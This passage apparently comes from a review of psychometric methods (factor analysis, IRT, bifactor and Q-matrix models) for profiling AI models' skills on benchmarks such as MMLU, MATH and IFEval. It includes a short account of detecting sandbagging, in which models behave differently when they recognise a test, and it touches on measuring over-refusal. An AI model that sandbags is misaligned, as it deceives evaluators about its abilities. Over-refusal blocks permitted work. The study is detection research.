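Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed item-level responses from 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They used the benchmark designers' subject groups to fit a confirmatory model with two abilities, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for everything else. This fixed the number of factors in advance rather than estimating it. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so they share about 93% of their variance.

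Adding a second ability still improves predictions slightly. Paquin and Jain hid 5% of the answers, about 704,000, and predicted them using models with one and two abilities. The log-likelihood was 243.6 points higher with two abilities, and chance would almost never produce a gain that consistent. On average, the second ability raised the predicted probability of the actual answer by a factor of only about 1.0003.

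Paquin and Jain also used an extended version of Fischer's model to break down item difficulty. Nine features of the question text, such as the depth of its logical structure and the rarity of its words, predicted 7.3% of the variance in difficulty among STEM items and 3.6% among the others. A higher density of named entities went with greater difficulty in STEM but not elsewhere, and this was the only one of the nine differences between the groups that remained significant under the strictest statistical test. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts. This conclusion goes well beyond the results, because the features explain so little of the variance and STEM is a poor stand-in for reasoning. As they acknowledge, the STEM items include college biology, which takes a lot of recall, and the non-STEM items include formal logic.

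#### At least two dimensions of safety

The evidence for several dimensions is clearer in safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each of eight safety benchmarks, then factor-analysed the resulting abilities of 134 AI models. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. One factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variance, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

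The first factor is strictness in refusing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. One factor can explain all these correlations if it loads positively on the first two benchmarks and negatively on OR-Bench-Hard. The second factor is needed because truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01).

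Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three factors but say their data aren't enough to choose between two and three. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two. Only two of the eight benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, define the third factor, which the researchers call contextual harm. These are also the only two scored by checking responses for particular strings of text, so the factor could reflect the scoring method as much as a tendency of the AI models.

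### AI Cartography

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, is the largest comparison of possible structures. It uses the answers of over 4,000 AI models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning that combines many pieces of information), GPQA and the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

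The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random sample of items from each, fitted six confirmatory structures to that sample, and repeated this 400 times. The table shows the average results. RMSEA measures how far a structure's implied correlations are from the observed ones, so lower is better. AUC measures how well the structure predicts answers left out of the fit.

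| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | The same ability behind every item | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, with a general factor behind them all | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, with any correlations | 0.05 | 0.73 |
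| Bifactor | A general factor plus an unrelated specific factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific factors can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model, a form of multidimensional IRT in which every item has one weight on a general factor and one on a factor specific to its benchmark.

The specific factor is what a benchmark's items have in common beyond general ability. A specific score for mathematics therefore shows whether an AI model is better at mathematics than expected from its general score, not how good it is at mathematics overall. Suppose a mathematics item has difficulty 0 and a weight of 1 on both factors. An AI model with a general score of 2 and a mathematics score of −0.5 answers it correctly with probability 0.82. A model with a general score of 0 and a mathematics score of 1 has a lower probability,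 0.73, even though its profile shows mathematics as a strength.

The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks. Predictions don't add to this evidence, because independent factors predict left-out answers as well as the bifactor model does, even though they wrongly imply that no two benchmarks are correlated. An AI model's other answers on the same benchmark already show how good it is at that benchmark, so its results on other benchmarks add little to the prediction. The correlated bifactor model reproduces the correlations best but predicts left-out answers poorly, which suggests that its extra parameters are fitting noise.

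#### Shuffled benchmark labels

A flexible structure can fit well even if its grouping of items is meaningless. To check for this, Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned the items to the six benchmarks, keeping the number of items in each, and refitted the structures. They compared the fits using several measures, including CFI, which is 0 for a structure no better than assuming no correlations and 1 for a perfect fit.

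With the real benchmark labels, CFI was 0.76 for one general factor and 0.84 for the bifactor model. With shuffled labels, the bifactor model still reached about 0.80, so almost half of its advantage over a single factor came from having more factors. The rest depended on the real labels, which means they carry some information about which items belong together. But they are an incomplete guide, and none of the six structures reached the conventional standard of 0.95.

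#### Links that no structure explains

Hardy and colleagues then looked for pairs of items whose answers were still correlated after accounting for the factors. For each pair, they calculated how much the fit would improve if the two items' residuals could correlate. They found such pairs under every factor structure, and the structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. The main exception was MuSR and IFEval, whose items were less closely related than the structures implied.

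Local independence therefore fails for these factors. The test shows where it fails but not why. Two items may overlap in content, or some AI models may share a tendency that affects both, such as handling a required format badly or favouring a certain answer letter.

#### The contributor's share

A separate analysis split the variance in the AI models' benchmark scores by source. The benchmarks accounted for the largest part, 43%, because some are harder than others. The contributor accounted for about 9%, the architecture for 4%, and the type of tuning and deployment for 2%. "Contributor" means the Hugging Face account that submitted the AI model, combined with whether the model and its base model were still available.

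Differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't affect how AI models compare with each other. Excluding these differences raises the contributor's share of the remaining variance to about 15%. Hardy and colleagues attribute this share to things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data and tuning recipes. If a contributor submits many AI models made with the same recipe, the items that the recipe helps with will correlate across the whole table and may appear as a skill in a factor analysis.

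### Why the counts differ

The five analyses differ in almost every respect that could affect the number of factors:

| Analysis | AI models | Data | Choice of number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmark scores | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 task scores | Size of the factors and total variance explained | Eight factors |
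| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | 14,042 items | Two, fixed in advance | Correlation of 0.965 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 benchmark abilities | Fit and parallel analysis | Two or three factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Samples of items from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | One general and six specific factors |

One likely cause of the high correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability is the wide range of strength among the AI models. The models in Paquin and Jain's data have from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. Weak models fail at both kinds of question and strong ones succeed at both, which pushes the correlation towards 1. If general strength varied only a third as much and the differences between the two abilities stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.965 to about 0.75. A general factor found in a wide pool of AI models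 may therefore be much weaker among the few leading models a buyer is choosing between. None of the five analyses isolates this effect.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A skill can only become a factor if several benchmarks require it. If only one does, the skill ends up in that benchmark's unshared part. Maimon and colleagues included eight tasks that involve reading or summarising documents, and these form their own factor. Haznitrama and colleagues had only one long-document benchmark among their ten. The number of benchmarks also limits how many factors can be estimated. Ten benchmarks give 45 correlations, which is enough to estimate the loadings of six factors but not seven. With eight benchmarks, the limit is four.

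Haznitrama and colleagues found a hint of what the ten benchmarks may leave out. They gave ten AI models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but the part made up of visual puzzles known as Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be as high as about 0.7, but a set of benchmarks with several visual puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

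Rules for when to stop adding factors also differ in strictness. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor that explains more variance than one average task, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient when a table has few rows and many columns. In a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 factors would pass. Strong common factors leave less random variance from which spurious ones can form, so this doesn't show that the eight factors are noise, but passing Kaiser's rule is weak evidence for the smallest of them.

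But the stopping rule can't account for the whole gap between one factor and eight. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, the general factor explains as much variance as 7.5 average benchmarks, which leaves 2.5 benchmarks' worth for all other factors. Even Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than one average benchmark, could have added at most two more.

Factor names can make results look more different, or more alike, than they are. In an exploratory analysis, researchers name the factors after seeing which tasks have high loadings, and the same loadings often suit several names. Maimon and colleagues' seventh factor combines faithful summaries with arithmetic, which they attribute to a shared need for precision. Another reader might have called it working memory or care with long inputs. Maimon and colleagues present eight factors as a workable level of detail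 for their tasks, not as the one correct number of skills.

### What remains for a profile

If most of the variance is general, a profile of separate benchmark scores largely repeats one number. The bifactor model shows how much is left after removing it. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliability, which is the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between AI models and not noise. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85. For the benchmarks, the median results were:

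| Benchmark | Separate ability, general factor included | Specific factor, general factor removed |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Instruction following and mathematics scores carry usable information beyond general ability. Most of what MMLU-Pro and BBH measured reliably was general ability, and the samples from GPQA and MuSR were not reliable to begin with. These reliabilities come from small samples of items, so a low value doesn't prove that a specific factor is useless. Ten times as many comparable items would raise a reliability of 0.29 to 0.80, according to the standard formula for the effect of test length. MMLU-Pro has nearly 12,000 items, more than enough for that, while MuSR has only 712.

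The specific factors also behave differently from the general one. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, which fits the idea that larger models store more facts, and the other five changed by at most 0.13 in either direction. The IFEval factor depended on training and set-up instead. AI models that used a chat template, which puts each prompt into the form of a conversation, scored 1.82 higher on it. They scored 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor, though that estimate was much less stable. Because the data are observational, they can't show that training a model to follow instructions harms its reasoning. Still, two AI models of the same general strength can differ in ways that a single score doesn't capture.

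Individual answers contain more information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of their 134 AI models and found 41 pairs whose abilities a 40-item test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. These pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 items. Some of these differences are noise, since the same AI model doesn't always repeat its answers.

They also used unexpected answers to detect sandbagging, in which an AI model behaves differently because it recognises a test. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only on some items. Models that were cautious only on some items refused some requests that models usually answer and answered others that models usually refuse. A check for such improbable patterns detected at least 80% of these models, with a false alarm rate of 10%. It detected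 only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary strict model. Comparing each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model detected 84% of those that were cautious throughout.

#### Small dimensions that improve prediction

Stopping rules based on variance favour skills on which many AI models differ. Suppose 2% of the tested models have a skill that raises their score on a benchmark by one standard deviation. The skill accounts for only about 2% of the variance in that benchmark. Most rules would discard it, although it makes a large difference to the models that have it.

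The second ability in MMLU seems to matter for only a minority of models. For 83.5% of the AI models Paquin and Jain studied, the STEM and non-STEM abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, so one score describes these models well. But Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM, and other models tuned for reasoning also tended to be stronger in STEM. That difference would matter to someone choosing a model for engineering work.

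Of the 50 AI models with the best overall MMLU scores, 11 were not in the top 50 for STEM. Paquin and Jain repeated the comparison with random sets of items, each the same size as the STEM part, and on average about seven of the 50 dropped out. When they drew whole subjects at random instead of single items, about 11 dropped out, as with STEM. The change in the top 50 is therefore not evidence that STEM is a separate ability, though the improved prediction of hidden answers is.

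Improving predictions is a stronger reason to keep a dimension than explaining a large share of the variance, but it doesn't show that the dimension is a skill, and the same is true of the columns of a Q-matrix. Whether an extra dimension helps also depends on the number of answers. Hofmann and colleagues found that extra abilities made predictions worse when they had only a few items per AI model, whereas Paquin and Jain had more than 13,000 per model. With that many answers, even a dimension that explains very little of the variance can be worth including in a profile.

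## Adding item text: skill profiles fitted to AI benchmark data

A factor or Q-matrix column found from responses alone has no name until someone reads the items behind it. In several recent studies of AI models, researchers instead start with the text of the questions to decide which items share a skill, then use the responses to estimate which models have it. Every skill then has a name from the start, but the risk is that a profile with sensible names looks convincing even if the responses barely support it.

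The studies differ in how much they use the responses to determine the Q-matrix. Liu, Xu and Gu draft a Q-matrix from item text and then revise it using the responses. *SkillEval* also builds its Q-matrix from text but never revises it. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts write and label finance questions, while Zhang, Gong and colleagues had experts check a language model's labels for mathematics questions.

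| Study | Supplied by text or experts | Learned from responses |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Number and names of skills, draft Q-matrix | Final Q-matrix, yes/no profiles, guesses and slips |
| *SkillEval* | Skill names, whole Q-matrix, text features of each item | Skill levels, how text features translate into difficulty, how skills combine |
| Kuang and colleagues | Skill names, whole Q-matrix | Hidden factors that link AI models, questions and concepts |
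| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | Skill names, whole Q-matrix | Skill levels, item difficulties, how skills combine |

### Drafting a Q-matrix from item text

Liu and colleagues took from the Open LLM Leaderboard the answers of 4,491 AI models to 1,324 competition-style problems in MATH Level 5. They removed every model with an accuracy below 5% and every problem that fewer than 5% of the models solved, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems. Models and problems with extreme scores can disrupt the estimation, but this filter may also have removed any skill that only the few strongest models had.

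To draft the Q-matrix, the researchers joined each problem to its worked solution and converted the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compressed each embedding to 20 numbers and grouped the items by repeatedly merging the closest clusters. MATH sorts its problems into seven types, such as algebra and geometry, and a penalty discouraged merging across types. This produced 28 clusters of at least ten items, each within a single type. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed names for the skills behind the clusters, and the researchers compared these names with each cluster's characteristic words.

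Each cluster became one skill, so the draft Q-matrix assigns each item exactly one skill. DINA was chosen because it can model items that require several skills, but any such combinations have to come from the response data.

### One round of updates

The estimation uses the draft as a prior. Each entry of the final Q-matrix has a prior probability of 0.9 of agreeing with the draft, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 against adding a requirement the draft doesn't list. The algorithm then repeats a round of updates similar to the Gibbs sampling described earlier.

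Suppose that AI models with all the required skills solve an item with probability 0.53, and the others with probability 0.15. These are close to the averages in the fitted model. The round begins with the skill profiles. To decide whether an AI model has the skill "Vector Operations", the algorithm uses only items that require that skill and whose other required skills the AI model currently has. A right answer is 3.5 times as likely if the AI model has the skill (0.53/0.15), and a wrong answer is 1.8 times as likely if it lacks the skill (0.85/0.47). If the AI model solved five of twelve such items, the algorithm records the skill as present with probability 0.90. With three of twelve, the probability is 0.18.

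The algorithm next updates the entries of the Q-matrix. Suppose the draft lists only "Vector Operations" for an item, and the algorithm has to determine whether to add "Solve Equations". Only AI models that currently have the first skill but lack the second are informative. They solve the item with probability 0.53 if it doesn't require "Solve Equations" and 0.15 if it does. If three out of ten solved it, their answers are only 1.4 times as likely with the extra requirement as without it. The prior against the requirement is stronger than this evidence, so the probability of adding it is 0.14. If 30 out of 100 solved it, the answers are 37 times as likely with the requirement, and the probability of adding it rises to 0.80.

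Finally, the algorithm updates the guess and slip of each item. It counts the AI models that now have all the required skills and how many of them solved the item, then blends these counts with those from earlier rounds. Suppose the running counts are 900 AI models and 480 successes, the new counts are 1,000 and 520, and the new round has a weight of 0.1. The blended counts are 910 and 484, which gives a success rate of 0.53 and a slip of 0.47. The algorithm calculates the guess in the same way, using the AI models that lack a required skill. Later rounds get smaller weights, so the estimates stabilize.

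The algorithm is fast. A simulated data set with 3,000 test-takers, 2,000 items and 30 skills took under seven minutes on average.

The prior is weak compared with a full column of responses, since two right answers can outweigh odds of 9 to 1. It matters most for entries where few AI models provide information. It also helps keep the columns tied to their names, although the responses can still change a column so much that its name no longer fits.

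### Items whose skills changed

One item in the study is to find all possible values of a + b, where a and b are real numbers and the equations x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 share a root. The draft Q-matrix lists the skill "Complex Numbers and Roots" for this item, and the final Q-matrix replaces it with "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions". Liu and colleagues defend the change by arguing that the problem requires algebraic manipulation, not explicit calculation with complex numbers.

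The worked solution only partly supports them. Multiplying the first equation by the common root r and subtracting the second gives r³ = 1. If r is 1, then a + b = −1. The other two cube roots of 1 are complex and require a = b = 1, so a + b = 2. An AI model that ignored complex roots would miss the second answer. The solution also doesn't obviously involve the range of a function.

In another case, the responses partly corrected an obvious mistake. The draft had put a problem about the areas between concentric circles under "Triangle Inequality". The final Q-matrix adds "Circles and Angles", but it keeps the wrong label and also adds "Range of Functions".

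Liu and colleagues print 45 items, which they selected to cover all 28 skills. Each item had a single skill in the draft; 14 items kept only that skill, 29 gained at least one more, and two lost their draft skill. A problem about the determinant of a system of equations ended up with seven skills, including "Game Theory with Integers" and "Word Problem with Percentage". The researchers call some of the added skills noise, but they had no fixed rule for deciding which. For example, they accept "Game Theory with Integers" as strategic reasoning for a problem about summing the elements of subsets, but dismiss it as noise for one about summing odd numbers.

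The final Q-matrix adds "Solve Equations" to 14 of the 31 items that changed. Those items may require the skill, since much of mathematics involves solving equations. The additions could also result from DINA having no term for general ability, which means it can only explain why some AI models are stronger overall by giving them more skills. A skill that strong AI models have and weak ones lack will then look like a requirement of many items, whatever the skill is called. The printed items are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

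### Simulations that start from a good draft

To test the algorithm, Liu and colleagues simulated answers from known profiles and a known Q-matrix. They made the draft Q-matrix by replacing a random 10% of the true one's entries with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. About half of the replacements matched the original entries by chance, so about 95% of the draft's entries were correct.

This draft is better than one could reasonably expect from text, but with 30 skills, only about 21% of its rows are entirely correct. The algorithm raised this to between 86% and 100%, depending on the amount of data, the noise and the strength of the prior. It can therefore repair scattered random errors, but errors from text clustering are more systematic. The draft for MATH leaves out any second skill an item requires, and it may group items that share a topic but require different skills.

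Profiles were harder to recover. These are the results for 30 skills, with ranges covering 500 to 3,000 test-takers and both strengths of prior:

| Items | Guess and slip | Single skills right | Whole profiles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 97.6–98.2% | 51.0–61.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 99.7–99.8% | 92.2–94.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 97.7–97.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |

At 98% accuracy per skill, an AI model's full profile of 30 skills would be correct only about 55% of the time (0.98^30) if errors were independent. The MATH data most resemble the first row. They have 903 items and 28 skills, and having the required skills raises the chance of success by 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 in the noisy simulations. Even if the fitted model were exactly right, many of the 2,765 profiles would probably contain at least one error.

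Liu and colleagues also quote Gu and Xu's proof that the errors of joint estimation shrink to zero as the data grow, but the theorem assumes that every possible profile occurs. There are 268 million possible profiles and only 2,765 AI models, so at most one profile in 97,000 can occur. The theorem's bound on errors in the Q-matrix also grows as the rarest profile becomes rarer, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The method may still work, because the algorithm did well in the simulations with 15 skills, which also had far fewer test-takers than the 32,768 possible profiles.

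A fit without the text prior would show how much the text contributes. Setting the prior probability of agreement to 0.5 would produce such a fit, because it removes the draft's influence. Liu and colleagues report no such fit for MATH or for the simulations, and their appendix contains only the list of skills and the 45 annotated items. It is therefore unknown whether the responses alone would produce anything like the 28 skills, or whether a different draft would lead to different profiles that fit equally well.

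### Mastery that fails half the time

In the fitted model, AI models that have every skill an item requires still fail it about half the time. The average failure rate could be either 53% or 47%, since the paper reports 0.53 as the average "slipping parameter" but labels it with the symbol used for the chance of success in its formulas.

Either would be a very high slip for a DINA model. The slips also correlate at −0.88 with the share of AI models that solved each item, so they mostly reflect how hard the items are. Two problems can require the same skill but differ greatly in difficulty, and with yes/no skills, DINA can account for this only through the slips. As a result, an AI model can count as having a skill even if it solves well under half of the items that require it. With the success rates in the worked example, it needs to solve only about a third of the informative items.

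The average mastery of each skill is also difficult to interpret. It ranges from 0.31 for "Congruence and Modular" to 0.50 for "Integer Constraints" and "Common Divisors or Multiples", and the five highest averages are all 0.49 or 0.50. If an AI model's answers contain no information about a skill, the algorithm chooses between mastery and non-mastery with equal probability, so the estimated mastery is 0.5. An average near 0.5 can therefore mean that half the AI models have the skill or that the responses contain little information about it.

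Liu and colleagues conclude that AI models are better at structured algebra and rule-based reasoning than at problems with geometric or combinatorial structure. The ranking fits this only loosely, since "Solve Equations" is among the weakest skills at 0.39 and "Triangle Inequality" is among the strongest at 0.49.

An AI model's mastery, averaged over all 28 skills, has a rank correlation of 0.96 with its accuracy. The researchers present this as support for the profiles. The correlation does show that the method tracks overall strength, but almost any way of dividing the items into 28 groups would also produce a high correlation. It is therefore not evidence that an AI model is better at one skill than at another, which is the claim that needs support.

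Some differences between families of AI models do look like specialisation. DeepSeek models average 0.58 on "Common Divisors or Multiples" and 0.20 on "Vector Operations", while Qwen models range from about 0.55 to 0.75 on nearly every skill. Plain accuracy on the items in each cluster might show the same contrast without a diagnostic model, but the paper doesn't compare it with these figures.

AI models based on LLaMA-2 averaged 28.5% accuracy, while those based on the newer LLaMA-3 versions averaged 12% to 16%. This surprising result probably comes from the filter, which removed every AI model below 5%. The LLaMA-2 average covers only the derivatives that passed, and these may be unusual.

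### SkillEval: a fixed Q-matrix from a language model

*SkillEval* has a broader scope, with 3,811 AI models and 9,523 items from MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. The language model GPT-4o-mini named two to four skills for each item, which produced 13,276 different labels. The researchers converted the labels into embeddings and merged similar ones until 100 clusters remained, each representing one skill. An item counts as requiring a skill if at least one of its labels is in that skill's cluster.

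The responses influenced the design of this Q-matrix, because the researchers chose the clustering method and the number of skills partly by how well the resulting profiles predicted answers. But the responses never change the finished matrix, so they can't add a requirement that the language model missed.

Each AI model has a level between 0 and 1 on every skill. For each skill an item requires, the statistical model calculates

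discrimination × (level − difficulty)

and passes these values to the kind of neural network that Zhang, Gong and colleagues used, which converts them into the chance of a right answer. An AI model with a level of 0.7 on a skill gets a value of 0.15 for an item with a difficulty of 0.4 and a discrimination of 0.5. Skills that the item doesn't require enter as zero. Unlike in the earlier study, the difficulty and discrimination come from the item's text, through a formula that the responses help to fit. This makes it possible to predict answers to questions that no AI model has yet attempted.

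Because the network learns how skills combine, it doesn't have to apply the DINA rule to every item. On one BBH problem about people trading books, AI models with both listed skills succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 33% or 22% for those with only one, depending on the skill, and 10% for those with neither. On an IFEval item, the success rates were 93% with both skills, 97% with only the first, 42% with only the second and 12% with neither. The BBH item roughly follows the DINA rule, while the first skill alone was enough for the IFEval item. The researchers picked these items as illustrations, so the results don't show how common either pattern is.

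### Do the labels fit the questions?

Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 pairs of a skill and a question, covering all 100 skills, and judged whether answering each question required the skill. A majority approved 652 pairs (83.6%), and the annotators agreed fairly well (kappa of about 0.71). This is good evidence that most assignments make sense. However, the annotators did not look for required skills missing from the list, and the earlier DINA examples showed how a missing requirement can distort a profile.

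They also saw revised skill names, which may matter because some of the original clusters are very broad. One cluster, about the truthfulness of nested statements, contains 1,880 items, a fifth of the total. It includes both puzzles about who is lying and questions about cause and effect. But 36 of the 100 skills have fewer than ten items.

The labels also depend on what the language model reads. The researchers relabeled 2,470 items, once from the question alone and once from the question with its solution. The two sets of labels shared 37% of their words, compared with 73% for two runs on the question alone. A second language model had no clear preference between the two versions. There may be several reasonable ways to describe what an item requires, and a profile depends on which one the researchers chose.

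### Stable profiles and the IRTNet comparison

*SkillEval* produces nearly the same profiles each time the statistical model is refitted. Across five fits with different random starting values, the levels on the same skill had an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation between fits was about 0 for IRTNet, a neural form of multidimensional IRT that describes each AI model with hundreds of unnamed numbers.

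Much of this contrast follows from the design, because IRTNet's axes can rotate freely, while the fixed Q-matrix in *SkillEval* ties each number to the same items every time. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers rotated each IRTNet fit to match the others as closely as possible. The correlation rose to 0.43 with 232 dimensions, 0.17 with 512 and 0.10 with 1,024.

Rotation therefore explains only part of IRTNet's instability. The model has so many dimensions that many of them may hold little but noise. Two fits could also contain the same information but differ in ways that rotation can't correct, for example if the axes of one were stretched or tilted relative to the other's.

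Profiles need high stability to be usable, because nobody could act on a diagnosis that changes with the random seed. But stability isn't evidence that the skills are real. If someone assigned the items to 100 arbitrary groups and kept those groups fixed, each AI model's level on a large group would also be about the same in every fit.

### Predicting answers

The simplest rival to a profile of 100 skills is a single ability. The researchers hid some of the answers and compared how well different statistical models predicted them, using AUC as the measure:

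| Statistical model | Hidden answers to known items | Answers to new items |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IRT, one ability | 86.2 | Not possible |
| IRTNet, 232 to 1,024 dimensions | 81.4–81.7 | 75.0–75.4 |
| *SkillEval*, 100 skills | 81.7 | 72.2 |

(AUC is in percent here.)

The one-ability model predicts answers better than *SkillEval* does with 100 skills, but the two also differ in how they estimate item difficulty and discrimination. The one-ability model estimates both separately for every item from thousands of AI models' answers to it. *SkillEval* estimates both from the item's text, and questions with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. IRTNet, which can also predict answers to new items, describes AI models far more flexibly than *SkillEval* but does no better on known items. This suggests that less accurate item difficulties cause much of the gap.

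A fair test would give both statistical models the same information about the items. The researchers could estimate a separate difficulty for every item in the 100-skill model, or restrict the one-ability model to difficulties based on the items' text. They report neither version, so the table can't show whether the 100 skills improve predictions.

Another experiment comes closer to an answer. The researchers fitted the statistical model to 3,048 AI models and then tested it on 200 new ones. They predicted each new AI model's results twice, first with the average profile, before seeing any of its answers, and then with a profile based on its answers to 7,618 other items. For each AI model, they measured how well the predictions separated the new items it solved from those it failed. The average AUC was 0.68 with the average profile and 0.69 with the AI model's own profile, so almost all the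 predictive power came from knowing which items are hard for AI models in general.

An AI model's own answers were much more useful for predicting its scores on whole benchmarks. The average error fell from 9.5 percentage points with no answers to 6.1 with answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and 4.2 with all the answers. Answers to 20 adaptively chosen questions predicted the scores as well as answers to 100 random ones. The skill profile needed more answers to stabilize. After 100 adaptively chosen questions, its levels had an average correlation of only 0.53 with those based on all the answers.

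*SkillEval* also uses the profiles for routing, sending each question to the AI model most likely to answer it correctly. This gave 65.7% correct answers on 1,905 new items, compared with 61.6% for always using the AI model that had done best on the training items. The gain is about 78 items, 44 of them from MATH. A simpler rule would have achieved much of this gain. The one-ability router always picks the same AI model, which did better on MATH and GPQA than the overall leader. Using that model for those two benchmarks and the leader for the other three would have given 64.1%, although this rule was chosen with hindsight.

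Predictions failed for unfamiliar kinds of questions. When MuSR and IFEval were left out of the fitting, the AUC for predicting their answers was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most IFEval items involved only skills that the other benchmarks also tested, although some IFEval skills appeared in none of them. A skill level estimated on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to another, even when the skill has the same name in both.

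### Skills beyond overall accuracy

An AI model's estimated skill levels correlate at 0.73 with its accuracy on new items that require each skill. This correlation is hard to interpret because it compares different skills within one AI model. If the items for one skill are easy for all AI models, they will all have a high estimated level and high accuracy on that skill.

The appendix to *SkillEval* reports a stricter test on the 41 skills with at least ten new items. For each skill, the researchers took the correlation across AI models and removed the part that overall accuracy could explain. They repeated this with accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, then with accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. As a control, they shuffled the new items' skill assignments within each benchmark.

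| Accuracy taken into account | Remaining correlation | With shuffled items |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Each of five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The first row shows that the profiles contain more than overall strength. But shuffled items still give a correlation of 0.22, so much of the remaining correlation comes from differences between benchmarks, such as a model being good at MATH and poor at IFEval. With those differences removed, the second row still shows a small correlation that the shuffled items don't reproduce, which is the study's best evidence that the skill labels matter.

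The last row suggests that an AI model's 100 skill levels add almost no information beyond its accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. Some overlap was likely because the prompt used to get skill labels from GPT-4o-mini included the name of the subtask. Random variation in the accuracies also limits how large any of these correlations could be, particularly for skills with only ten new items, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

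The profiles do pass one plausibility check. The researchers compared 81 base models with versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Fourteen skills differed reliably, and eleven of them were higher in the trained versions. Most of these eleven concerned following instructions. Comparing plain IFEval scores would probably have led to the same conclusion.

### Expert labels in finance and mathematics

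Expert labels avoid some of the problems of machine-read text. For FinCDM, a diagnosis method for finance, Kuang and colleagues started with 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam and wrote three new questions for each. The three experts, an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor, reviewed one another's questions. Their agreement score on which concept each question tested was 0.94 out of 1. Gierl and colleagues recommend this order, choosing concepts before writing questions. It also guarantees that every concept has questions. When the experts labelled 101 accounting questions from an existing benchmark, they found only 38 of the 70 concepts.

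Thirty AI models answered the 210 questions. The estimation describes each question by a set of hidden factors and looks for values that reproduce two tables at once, the response matrix and the expert Q-matrix:

responses ≈ questions × AI models

Q-matrix ≈ questions × concepts

"Questions" stands for the same table of factor values in both lines. Multiplying the AI models' factor values by the concepts' factor values then gives each AI model a mastery score for each concept.

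Kuang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.94 and an AUC of 0.987, far above two other methods. These figures measure how well the factors reproduce the answers used to estimate them, not how well they predict new answers. With one factor for each of the 30 AI models, the method could reproduce the response matrix exactly even if the factors captured nothing about finance.

Three questions per concept are also few for a diagnosis. In the researchers' own check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile showed that it lacked two concepts, and the model had answered all six questions on them incorrectly. Five auditors who labelled these questions without seeing the original labels mostly named the same two concepts. This supports the labels, but counting the wrong answers would have led to the same diagnosis.

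Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested their mathematics profiles on new items and reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.50 for their one-ability baseline. They gave every new item the same difficulty and discrimination, so the baseline predicted that a given AI model had the same chance of success on all of them. Because they calculated AUC separately for each model, the baseline would have scored 0.50 whatever the data.

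The 35-ability version can make different predictions for different items because their labels differ. Part of its success may come from labels that mark items as hard for all models, such as advanced topics. A more demanding baseline would predict each answer from the average accuracy of all AI models on items with the same labels. *SkillEval* did test an average profile, which was almost as good as an individual one.

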